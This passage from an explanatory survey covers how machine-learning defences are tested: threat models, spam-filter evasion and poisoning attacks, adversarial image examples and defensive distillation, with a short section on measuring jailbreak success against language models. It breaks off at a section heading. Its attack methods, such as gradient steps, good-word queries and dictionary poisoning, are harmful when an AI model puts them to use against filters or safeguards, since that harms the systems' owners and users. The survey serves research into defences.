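# How the security of machine learning is tested: threat models and the evaluation of defences, 2004 to 2026

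## What a claim of security means for a learning system

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on computer systems that learn from data, and of defences against them. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field's first decade, traces it to 2004, when researchers showed that a few careful changes to the wording of a junk email could get it past a spam filter. Interest grew quickly after 2014, when researchers found that image-recognition networks make gross errors on pictures with alterations too small for people to notice. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the reference vocabulary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, counts more than 11,000 papers between 2021 and July 2024.

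Many papers in this field propose a defence and report that it works. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) write in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, that other researchers quickly show most of these claims to be wrong. The claims usually fail because the defence was tested against too weak an attacker, or because the paper never specified which attacker the defence was meant to stop.

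### What ordinary accuracy measures

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as malicious and harmless software. It computes a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters. It receives each input as a list of numbers called features, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph or the count of each word in an email. During training, an algorithm adjusts the parameters to bring the classifier's predictions closer to the known answers for a set of examples. The developers then run the classifier on a test set, which contains examples that were not used in training. Its accuracy is the share of these examples that it classifies correctly.

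Like an opinion poll, this procedure relies on a representative sample. *SoK*, a survey of the field by Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), explains that the procedure assumes the training data, the test data and the inputs the model will receive in use all come from one source (in statistical terms, one probability distribution). If they do, a good score on the test set predicts a good score in use. Most attacks break this assumption. The attacker either supplies inputs that the source would hardly ever produce or tampers with the training data so that the model learns from the wrong source.

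Accuracy is also an average, so a model may be wrong on nearly every input of some rare kind and still score close to 100%, because the test set contains almost none of them. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault, but an attacker has no reason to search at random.

### Goal, capability and knowledge

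No classifier withstands every conceivable attacker. An attacker who can overwrite the model's parameters will succeed, and so will one who can replace a photograph of a cat with a photograph of a dog. A claim of security therefore needs a threat model, which is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. Carlini and colleagues point out that without a threat model, either no experiment could contradict the claim or a trivial one would.

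An attacker may want to cause any error or one particular error. The maker of a malware detector worries about malicious programs that pass as harmless and may care little about harmless programs flagged as malicious. Biggio and Roli also distinguish among attacks that slip past a system without disrupting its normal operation, attacks that make it useless to its legitimate users, and attacks that extract private information.

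Capability covers which data the attacker can alter and by how much. Image research usually sets a perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), which is the largest change the test allows. Under the most common measure, no pixel may change by more than ε, for example 8 steps on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255. Researchers assume that such a small change cannot alter what the picture shows, so any change in the model's answer must be a mistake. Other fields need other limits. For example, altered malware must still work as malware.

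Limiting an attacker to small pixel changes is unrealistic, because real attackers seldom have a reason to stay within such limits. Carlini and colleagues concede this but defend the limits because they are precise enough to test, and because they think a model that fails under them will almost certainly fail under realistic conditions too. They also hold that if a defence is claimed to withstand changes up to a certain size under one distance measure, an attack that uses a larger change or a different measure may be well worth publishing but does not refute the claim.

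Biggio and Roli list four things an attacker might know: the training data, the set of features, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters. The usual names for attackers depend on how much of this they know.

| Attacker | Training data | Features | Algorithm | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | Known | Known | Known | Known |
| Grey-box (typical case) | Similar data from elsewhere | Known | Known | Estimated |
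| Black-box | Guessed | Partly guessed | Guessed | Unknown |

A grey-box attacker can collect similar data, train a substitute model on it, attack the substitute and then try the resulting inputs on the real target. This often succeeds, because inputs that mislead one model tend to mislead others that do the same job. A black-box attacker sends inputs to the system and studies the outputs. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), a study of defences for language models, divides black-box attackers into those who see the model's numerical scores for each possible output and those who see only the final text or label.

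The term "black-box" suggests that the attacker knows less than they do. Anyone attacking an animal classifier knows that its makers trained it on pictures of animals and that it computes its features from pixels. Biggio and Roli make this point against papers that describe their attacks as requiring no knowledge.

### Evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks

An evasion attack changes an input so that a trained model handles it wrongly. The altered input is called an adversarial example. A poisoning attack changes the training data so that the resulting model fails in a way the attacker wants. Some poisoning attacks raise the model's error rate. Others plant a backdoor by adding a chosen pattern to some training examples, and the model then behaves normally unless an input contains that pattern. Vassilev and colleagues note that backdoors are unusual in requiring the attacker to change both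 the training data and the later inputs.

Privacy attacks extract information about a model or the people in its training data without changing the model's behaviour. In membership inference, the attacker works out whether a particular record was in the training data. If a hospital trained a model only on the records of patients with a certain disease, learning that someone's record was among them reveals that person's diagnosis.

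### How an attacker finds the right change

A small photograph contains thousands of pixel values, and nearly all small random changes to them leave the model's prediction unchanged. To find the changes that matter, the attacker computes the gradient, which gives the rate at which the model's error rises as each pixel value increases. Together these rates form the direction in which a small step raises the error fastest. The attacker takes that step, recalculates the gradient and steps again, bringing the image back within the budget whenever it goes outside. The attack uses the same calculus as training, except that it changes the example instead of the parameters and raises the error instead of lowering it.

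White-box attackers can compute the model's gradient exactly. Others can use the gradient of a substitute model, or estimate the target model's gradient by shifting the input slightly in random directions and measuring how the target's scores change.

Biggio and Roli recount an episode that shows how much this matters. In 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov built a detector for malicious PDF files and tried to evade it themselves. Against one version, a nonlinear classifier (one whose score is not a simple weighted sum of the features), their most aggressive attack worked on only 0.025% of the malicious files. They suspected that the nonlinearity was protecting the model, but their attack was suited to linear classifiers. Biggio, Roli and their co-authors wrote an attack that followed the nonlinear model's gradient, and it succeeded. Šrndić and Laskov later used that attack to show that the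 kind of detector they had trusted was also vulnerable.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

The 0.025% was a sound measurement of what happened when an attack built for one kind of model was used on another, but that is of little use to anyone who has to rely on the detector. Cryptographers long ago settled on a rule against relying on such results. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist teaching in Paris, published six requirements for military ciphers, the second of which was that the system could fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. *Kerckhoffs’ Principle*, an encyclopedia entry (Petitcolas, 2023), gives the modern form, which is that the security of a cipher must rest on its keys alone and its users should treat everything else as public. The mathematician Claude Shannon put it more bluntly as "the enemy knows the system". Any secret may leak, so a system should depend on few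 secrets, and they should be easy to replace. A key can be changed much more quickly than the design of a cipher that a whole army uses.

For learning systems, the principle means that a defence should hold even when the attacker knows how it works. Carlini and colleagues apply it even to black-box attackers, who may not know the model's parameters but should be assumed to know the method. They allow secrets that the defender can easily replace and the attacker cannot recover by querying the model. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input meet these conditions, but a single fixed random vector added to every output does not, because an attacker who knows roughly what an output should have been can subtract that from the actual output to estimate the vector.

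The principle also separates two ways of testing. A static attack is fixed in advance, without regard to the defence under test. Examples include a set of images made to mislead an earlier, undefended model and a published list of prompts that once worked on a chatbot. An adaptive attack is designed or tuned with knowledge of the defence. Running a well-known attack program on its default settings is not adaptive, even though the program searches for a new adversarial example each time, because its developers tuned it on older defences. It may fail on a new defence for reasons unrelated to robustness. Nasr and colleagues find both shortcuts, static attacks and default settings, common in current work on language models.

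Real attackers rarely know the parameters of the system they attack. Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical kind, but they justify white-box tests as a way to measure the worst case. A model that truly withstands the best-informed attacker will also withstand less informed ones, but the reverse does not follow. Carlini and colleagues do not object if a company that fears only outsiders with limited access states that narrower threat model and tests against it. They do object to assuming an attacker who is unaware of the defence, and see no justification for studying that case. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner had included it in a 2017 paper, but only to show that some defences failed even against such a weak attacker. They regret not having made that purpose explicit, and they discourage others from citing the paper in support of such tests.

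### Why a test by attack gives only an upper bound

Suppose a model classifies 90 of 100 test images correctly when nobody interferes. Attack A, working within the agreed budget, finds changes that make the model misclassify 40 of those 90. The model's robust accuracy, the share of test inputs it still classifies correctly under a given attack, is reported as 50%. Attack B, run later on the same model with the same budget, succeeds on 85 of the 90 and leaves only five correct. The share of images that no permitted change could make the model misclassify was therefore never above 5%, and attack A had missed at least 45 vulnerable images.

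Attacks can prove that a model is vulnerable but not that it is secure. When an attack succeeds, it produces an altered image, and anyone can check that the model gets it wrong. When an attack fails, either no harmful change exists or the search missed it, and the result looks the same in both cases. Robust accuracy under any real attack is therefore an upper bound on true robustness, and further attacks can lower that bound but never raise it.

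Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, put the argument in mathematical form. Write ℓ(x′, y) for the model's loss, a numerical measure of its error, on an altered input x′ whose correct label is y. The quantity that matters is

true risk = average over inputs x of [ the largest ℓ(x′, y) for any x′ within ε of x ]

and the quantity that papers report is

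measured risk = average over inputs x of [ ℓ(x′, y) at the particular x′ the attack found ].

No attack can find a loss larger than the largest one, so the measured risk is never above the true risk. Uesato and colleagues call the gap between them the model's obscurity to that attack. Checking every possibility to close the gap is impractical, because a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and if each may move up to 8 steps either way, there can be as many as 17 to the power 3,072 candidate images.

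A defence can score far better against one attack than against a stronger one. Uesato and colleagues retested published image defences with an attack that estimates gradients by making small random changes to the input. The accuracy of PixelDefend fell from 75% to below 10%, and that of the High-level Guided Denoiser fell from 75% to zero. A model trained on adversarial examples stayed at about 47%, although before the retest it would have looked like the weakest of the three.

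One attack can also succeed on images where another fails. If attack A succeeds on three of the five images that survived B, the bound drops to 2%. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, a note on a software library for such tests, therefore recommends taking the worst result for each image before averaging. Many papers had instead listed an overall error rate for each attack and quoted the highest. If ten attacks each succeed on a different nine of the 90 images, that method gives an accuracy of 81%, even though the attacks together reduce it to zero.

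Some checks can reveal that an attack is broken even when there is no better attack to compare it with. Carlini and colleagues advise raising the attacker's budget step by step. The success rate should rise with the budget and reach 100% when there is no limit. A budget of half the brightness scale already lets the attacker turn any picture plain grey, so if a model still seems to beat random guessing at that budget, the test is faulty. If an attack without access to gradients does better than one with access, this suggests gradient masking, in which a defence hides useful gradients from the attacker without removing the model's errors. Passing all these checks still does not prove that a model is robust. Only a mathematical proof can guarantee a minimum level of robustness, and such proofs so far cover limited cases.

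### Counting successes

Many papers report the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. In the example above, B succeeded on 85 of the 90 images that the model had classified correctly before the attack, or 94%. Papers differ on whether to also count images that the model already got wrong.

The choice of what to count matters far more with language models. A jailbreak is a user's input that makes such a model break its developer's rules, and researchers commonly let the attacker try several times for each forbidden request. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) explains how repeated tries raise the reported success rate. A common version of the rate counts a request as a success if any of up to K responses succeeds. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^K. For p = 1%, the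 same attack has a success rate of 1% after one try and about 60% after 90. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) that many published conclusions about which system is safer, or which attack is stronger, rest on comparing rates that do not measure the same thing.

The upper-bound argument holds only if every recorded success is real. This is easy to check for a labelled photograph, but whether a chatbot's answer is harmful is a matter of judgement, which researchers often leave to another program. That program makes mistakes, and an attacker with 90 tries gives it 90 chances to make one, so a reported success rate can be too high as well as too low. Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand for this reason. *Position* (2025), subtitled "Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress", argues that the move to language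 models has left the field with problems that are less clearly defined, harder to solve and harder to evaluate than the image problems it had not yet solved.

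## Spam filters, 2004 to 2010

Most spam filters of the early 2000s classified messages by their words. The usual kind, a naive Bayes filter, scores each word by the logarithm of the ratio between how often it appeared in spam and how often it appeared in legitimate mail during training. "Viagra" gets a high positive score, and the name of the recipient's colleague gets a negative one. The filter adds up the scores and blocks the message if the total exceeds a threshold. It is called naive because it treats words as if they occurred independently.

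Spammers responded by padding their messages with innocent words, and the industry disagreed about whether this worked. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, noticed that vendors' opinions matched the products they sold. Postini and Cloudmark, which sold other kinds of filter, said that padding defeated Bayesian ones. Process Software, which sold a Bayesian filter, said that padding had little effect. Paul Graham, a pioneer of Bayesian filtering, agreed with Process Software. He argued that the most useful words, such as the names of a recipient's friends, differ from person to person, so spammers cannot know them.

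Graham-Cumming, who worked on a filter called POPFile, had tested both positions in 2004. When he added random words to a short spam, only 0.04% of the altered messages got through. He then let the simulated spammer learn which messages had arrived, using a remote image in each one. After sending 10,000 messages to a single user, he had a small set of words that could get a spam past the filter. Both camps could be right because the answer depended on what the spammer could find out, which neither camp had specified.

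### A game in which both sides have costs

In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) fully specified their attacker by describing spam filtering as a game between a spammer and a filter's owner. The spammer gains from each spam delivered and loses something with each change to a message, because too many changes would spoil the sales pitch. The owner gains from correct decisions and loses from wrong ones, and the loss is far larger for blocking a legitimate message than for letting spam through.

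The spammer's task is to find the cheapest set of changes that gets a given message through. Call the amount by which the message's score exceeds the threshold the gap. Each available change lowers the score by some amount and has a price, so the spammer solves this problem:

minimise the total price of the changes, subject to: total reduction in score ≥ gap.

Suppose the gap is 3.0, and the three most helpful words lower the score by 1.2, 1.0 and 0.9. Each word used reduces the spammer's gain by 1. The best two words lower the score by only 2.2, so the spammer needs all three, which lower it by 3.1 and reduce the gain by 3. Repeating the best word would not help, because this filter records only whether a word is present. The disguise is worthwhile if a delivered spam is worth 20 to the spammer, but if it is worth only 2, the spammer does better to leave the message alone.

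The spammer can take the most helpful words first when all words cost the same, but this can cost more than necessary when they don't. If the gap is 1.8 and the word worth 1.2 costs 3 while the other two cost 1 each, starting with the most helpful word costs 4 in total, although the other two would close the gap for 2. This is a version of the knapsack problem, for which nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Dalvi and colleagues handled it by rounding the scores to whole steps and solving for small gaps first, then using those solutions to solve for larger ones.

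They then designed a filter that accounts for these disguises. For each message that a plain filter would pass, the attacker-aware filter works out which spam messages a spammer would have turned into that message. It adds their probabilities to its estimate that the message is spam. A message that scores just below the threshold and contains the three words above therefore gets a higher estimate.

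The researchers tested both filters on Ling-Spam, a collection of 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spams. They simulated spammers who lost 1 point for each word they added, spammers who lost points for each character they added, and spammers who replaced words with synonyms. Spammers gained 20 points for each spam delivered. In the results below, the filters lost 10 points for blocking a legitimate message and 1 point for missing a spam.

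| Spammer's method | Spams missed by the plain filter (of 481) | Spams missed by the attacker-aware filter (of 481) |
|---|---|---|
| No changes | 94 | Not reported |
| Adding words | 481 | 93 |
| Adding words, priced by length | 477 | 94 |
| Replacing words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

The attacker-aware filter blocked at most one legitimate message in these tests. Raising the penalty to 1,000 made both filters more cautious but did not change the pattern. The plain filter missed 165 spam messages without an attack and all 481 after the spammer added words, while the attacker-aware filter missed 164.

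Each added word cost the spammer 1 and each delivered message was worth 20, so the spammer could add up to 20 words without a loss. Image researchers later dropped the costs and kept only a limit on how far an attacker could change the input, called a distance budget. A distance budget is easier to test, but it doesn't explain why the attacker would stop there.

### What the simulated spammer did not know

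Against spammers who added words, the attacker-aware filter did as well as the plain filter had done with no attack. It could do so because Dalvi and colleagues explicitly assumed that the spammer knew every parameter of the plain filter and believed it was still in use. The spammer therefore chose the best possible disguises against the plain filter, which amounted to a static attack on the new one. The new filter also contained an exact model of how the spammer chose those disguises.

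A lemma in the same paper suggests a way to evade the new filter. It shows that a spammer who uses the cheapest disguise never adds an unnecessary word. The attacker-aware filter therefore has reason to be stricter than the plain filter only if removing one of the message's innocent words would push it back over the threshold. In the example above, suppose that the original spam contains no innocent words and that the spammer adds two more, worth 0.8 each. The total reduction is now 4.7, which puts the message 1.7 below the threshold, and removing even the best word would not bring it back. The new filter would let this message through, as the plain filter does. The disguise would cost 5 instead of 3, still well below the value of a delivery.

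Dalvi and colleagues did not test a spammer of this kind, though they listed the best strategy against an attacker-aware filter first among their topics for future work. They did run a repeated game in which the spammer responded in each round. The spammer trained a new naive Bayes model on the current filter's decisions and worked out which disguises would fool that model with the least effort. The researchers justified this by showing that the copy was about as accurate as the filter it imitated. But two filters can be equally accurate on a batch of mail and still misclassify different messages, and the copy lacked the filter's check for disguises.

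The attacker-aware filter beat the plain one in every round of this game, but the two sides never reached a stable state. Once spammers overused a word, its score rose and they abandoned it. The score then fell, and spammers used the word again, so the filter's performance alternated between two values.

### Counting the attacker's queries

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, kept the costs but dropped the assumption that the spammer can see inside the filter. Their spammer knows which features the filter uses, has one message that it blocks and one that it passes, and can send test messages to an account behind the same filter to see which ones arrive. They asked how many test messages the spammer needs to find a message that gets through at close to the lowest possible cost. They considered a type of filter open to this attack if that number grows only polynomially with the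 number of features and the length of the filter's description.

Their results concern linear filters, such as naive Bayes, which compare a weighted sum of features with a threshold. If the features can vary continuously, the spammer can find an attack whose cost is as close to the minimum as desired. The spammer first finds a message at the threshold, then varies one feature at a time until the filter's decision changes. The spammer can work out each feature's weight from how far it had to move. The lowest-cost attack changes only the feature with the most effect per unit of cost.

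Words are harder, because each is either present or absent and the spammer cannot adjust it gradually. Lowd and Meek proved that even working out whether a given word can ever affect the decision is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. The spammer can still find a disguise that needs at most twice the minimum number of changes, without reconstructing the filter, if all changes count equally. The procedure starts from the legitimate message, treated as a version of the spam with many changes. It undoes each change that isn't needed to get past the filter, then tries to replace pairs of changes with a single different one, and stops when neither step works. If a disguise with fewer than half as many changes existed, one of its changes would have more effect than the two weakest changes in the current message combined, so the procedure would have found a replacement and continued.

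Lowd and Meek tested the attack on two linear filters trained on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. One was naive Bayes and the other was a maximum entropy filter, which sets its weights jointly to separate spam from legitimate mail. With a dictionary of 23,000 words, the median disguise took 23 changes and 261,000 queries against naive Bayes, and 10 changes and 119,000 queries against maximum entropy. With a list of the 1,000 most common words, the queries fell to 25,000 and 10,000 respectively, and the disguises needed only slightly more changes. More than half of the disguises used at most 17% more changes than the minimum, and none used more than 50% above it. These figures exclude the runs in which the attack failed to start, which were 16% of those against naive Bayes and 28% of those against maximum entropy.

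That many queries would be excessive for one message, but a spammer can find a good list of words once and reuse it for a whole campaign. *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, a companion paper by Lowd and Meek from the same year, measured how many words a spammer would have to add to get half of the currently blocked spam through.

| How the spammer finds words | Words needed against naive Bayes (queries) | Words needed against maximum entropy (queries) |
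|---|---|---|
| Guessing from public word counts | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| Testing words until enough good ones turn up | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Searching for the best words | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

The guesses in the first row were words that were much more common in news articles or ordinary English than in archived spam. Words picked at random from a dictionary made a message look more like spam, because so many spammers had already used them.

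On ordinary mail, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% fewer spams than naive Bayes, so anyone choosing by accuracy would have picked it, but it was easier to attack with queries. Nine well-chosen words defeated it because it gave some words very large weights.

Lowd and Meek also considered when an attack justifies the number of queries it needs. For a spammer who wants to get 10 million messages past a filter, 100,000 queries are reasonable. If the filter protects only 1,000 accounts, even 10,000 may be too many. Whether an attack is worthwhile therefore depends partly on how many people share the filter. Graham-Cumming recommended cutting off the spammer's feedback by blocking remote images and delivery-failure notices. That helps when each user has a personal filter, but a spammer with an account behind a shared filter doesn't need feedback from images or notices.

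### Retraining and the arms race

Lowd and Meek objected that the defence Dalvi's team had proposed the year before assumed a spammer who knew everything about the original filter, used an optimal strategy and knew nothing about the adjustment. They also considered adding random errors to the filter's answers, but a spammer could average these out by sending more test messages. The only defence they found effective was frequent retraining.

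The researchers tested retraining as a defence against good-word attacks on two filters. Before retraining, the attacks cut the amount of spam that naive Bayes blocked by 63% or 87%, depending on how the spammer had found the words, and cut the amount that maximum entropy blocked by over 99%. The researchers then retrained both filters with a few thousand recent messages, including disguised spams, and gave these extra weight. The same attacks now reduced the amount of blocked spam by 0.15% at most. But the spammer did not look for new words after the retraining, so this test had much the same gap as the one they had criticised. They acknowledged this, writing "We assume (and hope!)" that owners can retrain faster than spammers can find new lists.

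Biggio and Roli describe how spammers began in 2005 to put the whole advertisement into an attached picture, where a text filter could not read it. Filter makers responded with fingerprints of known spam images and with software that extracts text from pictures. Spammers then added noise to the pictures, much like the distorted letters that websites use to keep out bots, and researchers built classifiers to recognise such images by their appearance. The cost models of 2004 and 2005 did not cover moving text into a picture, because they listed only changes to words.

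Biggio and Roli call this pattern reactive because each side waits for the other to act. They recommend that designers instead anticipate attacks, simulate them and fix the important weaknesses before putting a system into use.

### Three ways to classify an attack

To plan ahead, defenders need a list of what attackers might do. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) provided one by classifying attacks on learning systems along three axes.

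| Axis | Options |
|---|---|
| Influence | Causative attacks alter the training data. Exploratory attacks leave training alone and probe or evade the trained system. |
| Security violation | Integrity attacks get harmful inputs through. Availability attacks cause so many errors that the system becomes unusable. |
| Specificity | Targeted attacks aim at one input or a few. Indiscriminate attacks aim at any input of a broad class. |

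The axes are independent, so they yield eight kinds of attack. Researchers now usually call causative attacks poisoning, and evasion is exploratory. Padding a spam with good words is an exploratory integrity attack. A causative integrity attack would influence the filter's training so that a later spam gets through. In the group's example, the spammer first sends harmless messages that read "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" and then sends the advertisement "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" A filter that only counts words cannot distinguish the two, so if it learns that the harmless version is legitimate, it will pass the advertisement too.

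A 2011 retrospective by several members of the same group (Huang, Joseph and colleagues) added privacy as a third kind of violation. Biggio and Roli based their threat model on this scheme, and the current US government taxonomy still groups attackers' goals under availability, integrity and privacy.

The 2006 paper also proposed defences, but described them as speculative. In *The security of machine learning* (2010), Barreno, Nelson and colleagues specified that the defender first commits to a learning algorithm, and the attacker, who may know the trained filter, then decides how to alter the data. They point out that Dalvi's team reversed this order, so the defender was always one step ahead. They add that the attacker-aware filter was suited only to a spammer who plays optimally. If the spammer changes nothing, that filter misclassifies some messages that the plain filter gets right.

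### Poisoning SpamBayes

Nearly all known attacks by real spammers were exploratory integrity attacks. The Berkeley group behind the taxonomy turned to causative availability attacks, which exploit the retraining that Lowd and Meek had recommended. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a free filter with more than 700,000 downloads, to make it block legitimate mail. A user who keeps losing real messages will switch the filter off and see all the spam. A dishonest contractor might also use such an attack to stop a customer from receiving a competitor's bid.

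In this threat model, the attacker can send messages on which the victim's filter will later train, and these messages always carry the label "spam". The labelling assumption is realistic because the messages really are spam. The attacker controls the text of the messages but has little control over their technical headers.

SpamBayes gives each word a score between 0 (legitimate) and 1 (spam):

score = share of spam with the word ÷ (share of spam with the word + share of legitimate mail with the word).

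It then pulls the scores of rarely seen words towards a neutral value and combines the most informative scores into a total for the message. By default, it labels a message legitimate if the total is at most 0.15, spam if it is above 0.9, and "unsure" in between.

Rare words make this easy to poison. In an inbox of 500 spams and 500 legitimate messages, a word that appears in five legitimate messages and no spam has a score of 0, leaving aside the adjustment for rare words. If an attacker adds ten spams containing the word, it appears in 2% of spam and 1% of legitimate mail, and its score rises to 0.66. Adding ten spams that contain a common word, found in 250 legitimate messages and 50 spams, would raise that word's score only from 0.17 to 0.19. As Huang and colleagues explain, any particular rare word is unlikely to appear in the next message, but most messages contain several rare words.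 An attacker who poisons all the rare words at once will therefore affect nearly every message.

In the dictionary attack, each attack message contains an enormous list of words. The researchers tried the Aspell spelling checker's English dictionary (about 98,600 words) and the 90,000 most common words from Usenet discussion groups, which include slang and misspellings. They also simulated an ideal attack that uses every word that could occur. Barreno and colleagues report the effect on legitimate mail when attack messages made up 1% of a training inbox of about 1,000 messages.

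| Word list | Classified as legitimate | Unsure | Classified as spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 97% | 2.5% | 0% |
| Aspell dictionary | 66% | 23% | 12% |
| Usenet words | 47% | 29% | 24% |
| Every possible word | 4.6% | 12% | 83% |

The figure of 1% understates the attacker's effort. Nelson and colleagues point out that in a larger inbox of 10,000 messages, 204 Usenet attack messages contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail. A limit on message length might have stopped them. The researchers thought they could adapt the attack to get round such checks but chose not to pursue that arms race, so their experiments do not show how well a less conspicuous version would work.

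They also tested a focused attack, which aims to block one future message. The attacker guesses some of its words, such as the names of a competitor's products and staff, and puts them in spam emails. In Barreno and colleagues' 1% experiments, the filter still classified 30% of targets correctly when the attacker guessed 30% of the target's words. That share fell to 5.8% when the attacker guessed half the words and to zero at 90%.

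### Rejecting harmful training messages

In one defence, Nelson and colleagues reset the two thresholds after each round of training, on the theory that an attack raises the scores of all mail alike. This kept legitimate messages out of the spam folder, but it also put almost all spam into the "unsure" category, even when attack messages were only 1% of the inbox.

Their other defence was Reject On Negative Impact, or RONI, which tests every new message before the filter learns from it. In the version that Barreno and colleagues describe, the defender trains one small filter without the new message and another with it, then compares their accuracy on a separate set of messages with known labels. The defender repeats this with several random samples and averages the change in accuracy. The defender also runs the same procedure on messages from the existing inbox to measure normal variation.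 If the change caused by a new message is more than three standard deviations below the median change for the inbox messages, the defender discards it.

RONI rejected every dictionary attack message, whichever word list the attacker had used. The share of legitimate mail classified correctly recovered to 95%, compared with 97% for a filter that had never been attacked. RONI also rejected about 3% of ordinary messages. This slightly reduced accuracy on legitimate mail, but the share of spam caught rose from 80% to 87%, perhaps because training on some ordinary messages makes the filter less accurate.

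RONI failed to stop most of the focused attacks. When the attacker knew every word of the target, RONI caught only a quarter of the attack messages, and 79% of the targets were still classified as spam or unsure. Barreno and colleagues explained that a dictionary attack makes the filter misclassify mail of every kind, so the damage shows up in the defender's test set. A focused attack is harder to detect this way because it affects one message that has not arrived yet, and the test set may contain nothing like it.

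They also noted that RONI made training take about 100 times as long in their unoptimised version, and that it might reject the first examples of a new kind of spam, which the filter most needs to learn from.

RONI's perfect score against dictionary attacks was on messages the researchers had designed before they considered RONI. RONI evaluates messages one at a time, so an attacker who knew about it could try spreading the words over many more messages so that each did little harm. Neither paper reports a test of this.

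The group did test gradual poisoning on another system, a detector of unusual network traffic. Huang and colleagues describe an attacker who adds a little extra traffic each week, slowly increasing the amount. Each week the operators remove whatever the detector flags and retrain it on the rest, including the extra traffic it missed, so it comes to treat more of that traffic as normal. When the attacker increased the extra traffic by 5% or more a week, the detector became significantly worse within a few weeks at spotting the attack that followed.

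## Defensive distillation and ten detectors, 2015 to 2017

The spam researchers had studied an attacker who wanted to deliver a message and lost something with every change to it. The work on images began instead with *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), in which Christian Szegedy and colleagues tried to understand what deep neural networks learn. These are classifiers that pass an input through many layers of simple calculations. The team searched for the smallest change to a picture that would change the network's label. The changes they found were almost invisible, although Biggio and Roli report that the team had expected to see the background or the shape of the object change.

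Szegedy and colleagues wondered how a network could do well on new pictures and fail on near-copies of them. They suggested that adversarial examples are so rare that a test set hardly ever contains one, yet so densely spread that nearly every picture has one close by. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, blamed the fact that networks behave almost linearly, so that many tiny changes add up. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of 3,072 pixel values and each weight is 0.1 or −0.1. Moving every value by only 0.03 in the helpful direction shifts the score by about 9. Their fast gradient sign method uses this. It computes the gradient once and moves every value by the same amount:

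x′ = x + ε × (the sign, + or −, of the gradient of the error at x).

### Distance in place of cost

This attacker had no profits or costs, so researchers limited the size of the change instead. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes three common measures of that size. L0 counts the altered pixels. L2 is the straight-line distance, or the square root of the sum of the squared changes. L∞ is the largest change to any single value. The budget of 8 brightness steps is an L∞ budget. Researchers usually rescale brightness to run from 0 to 1 and write this budget as ε = 8/255, or about 0.031.

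The choice of measure determines which changes the attacker may make. Two changes to a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels illustrate this. Each pixel has three values, for red, green and blue.

| Change | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every value moves by 8 steps | 1,024 | 1.74 | 0.031 |
| One black pixel turns white | 1 | 1.73 | 1 |

The two changes are almost the same size under L2, but only the first is within a budget of 8/255. Carlini and Wagner thought no distance measure matched human perception perfectly.

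### The dispute over 2014

Many newcomers dated the field from the discovery of these images. Biggio and Roli call this the primary misconception about adversarial machine learning, since work on spam filters had begun ten years earlier. They also complain that the newcomers rediscovered known results, such as attacks on a substitute model and repeated gradient steps within a limit. Biggio and his co-authors had published both in 2013, in the work that defeated the PDF detector, and had also fooled classifiers of handwritten digits. Biggio was still correcting the date in a talk in October 2025.

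Biggio and Roli have a stake in who gets the credit, and they accept that Szegedy's team made its discovery independently and that the invisibility of the changes was a surprise. But their complaint is also about how to test a defence. Szegedy's team looked for the smallest change that would alter a label, which suits a study of how sensitive a network is. An attacker who may change an image by a given amount has no reason to stop at the smallest change that works. Biggio and Roli recommend using the whole allowance to make the model as confident as possible in the wrong answer, then repeating the test with larger allowances.

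### How defensive distillation works

Most early attempts to protect networks failed or helped only a little, but defensive distillation looked like an exception. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues introduced it in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015). They adapted it from distillation, a way of training a small network to imitate one too large to run on a phone.

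The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score for each class, called a logit. A function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of class i = exp(zᵢ/T) ÷ [exp(z₁/T) + exp(z₂/T) + … + exp(z_N/T)].

Here z₁ to z_N are the scores for the N classes and T is the temperature, which is normally 1. A higher temperature evens out the probabilities. Scores of 4, 2 and 0 give 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6% at T = 1, but 36.7%, 33.2% and 30.1% at T = 20.

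Defensive distillation has four steps:

1. Train a network on the usual labels at a high temperature, such as 100.
2. Run it on its own training images at that temperature and record the probabilities.
3. Train a second network of the same design at the same temperature, using the recorded probabilities as labels.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and put the second network into use.

The recorded probabilities contain more information than the original labels. For a badly written 7, they might be 60% for a 7 and 40% for a 1, so the second round of training does not push the network towards certainty. Papernot and colleagues expected this to make the network's output change more gradually around each image. Gradients would then be small, and an attacker would have to change the image more. They proved that a higher temperature shrinks the gradients if the raw scores stay the same. They had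 only an intuition that the benefit would survive the return to T = 1, and said this needed further analysis.

### A fall from 96% to 0.45%

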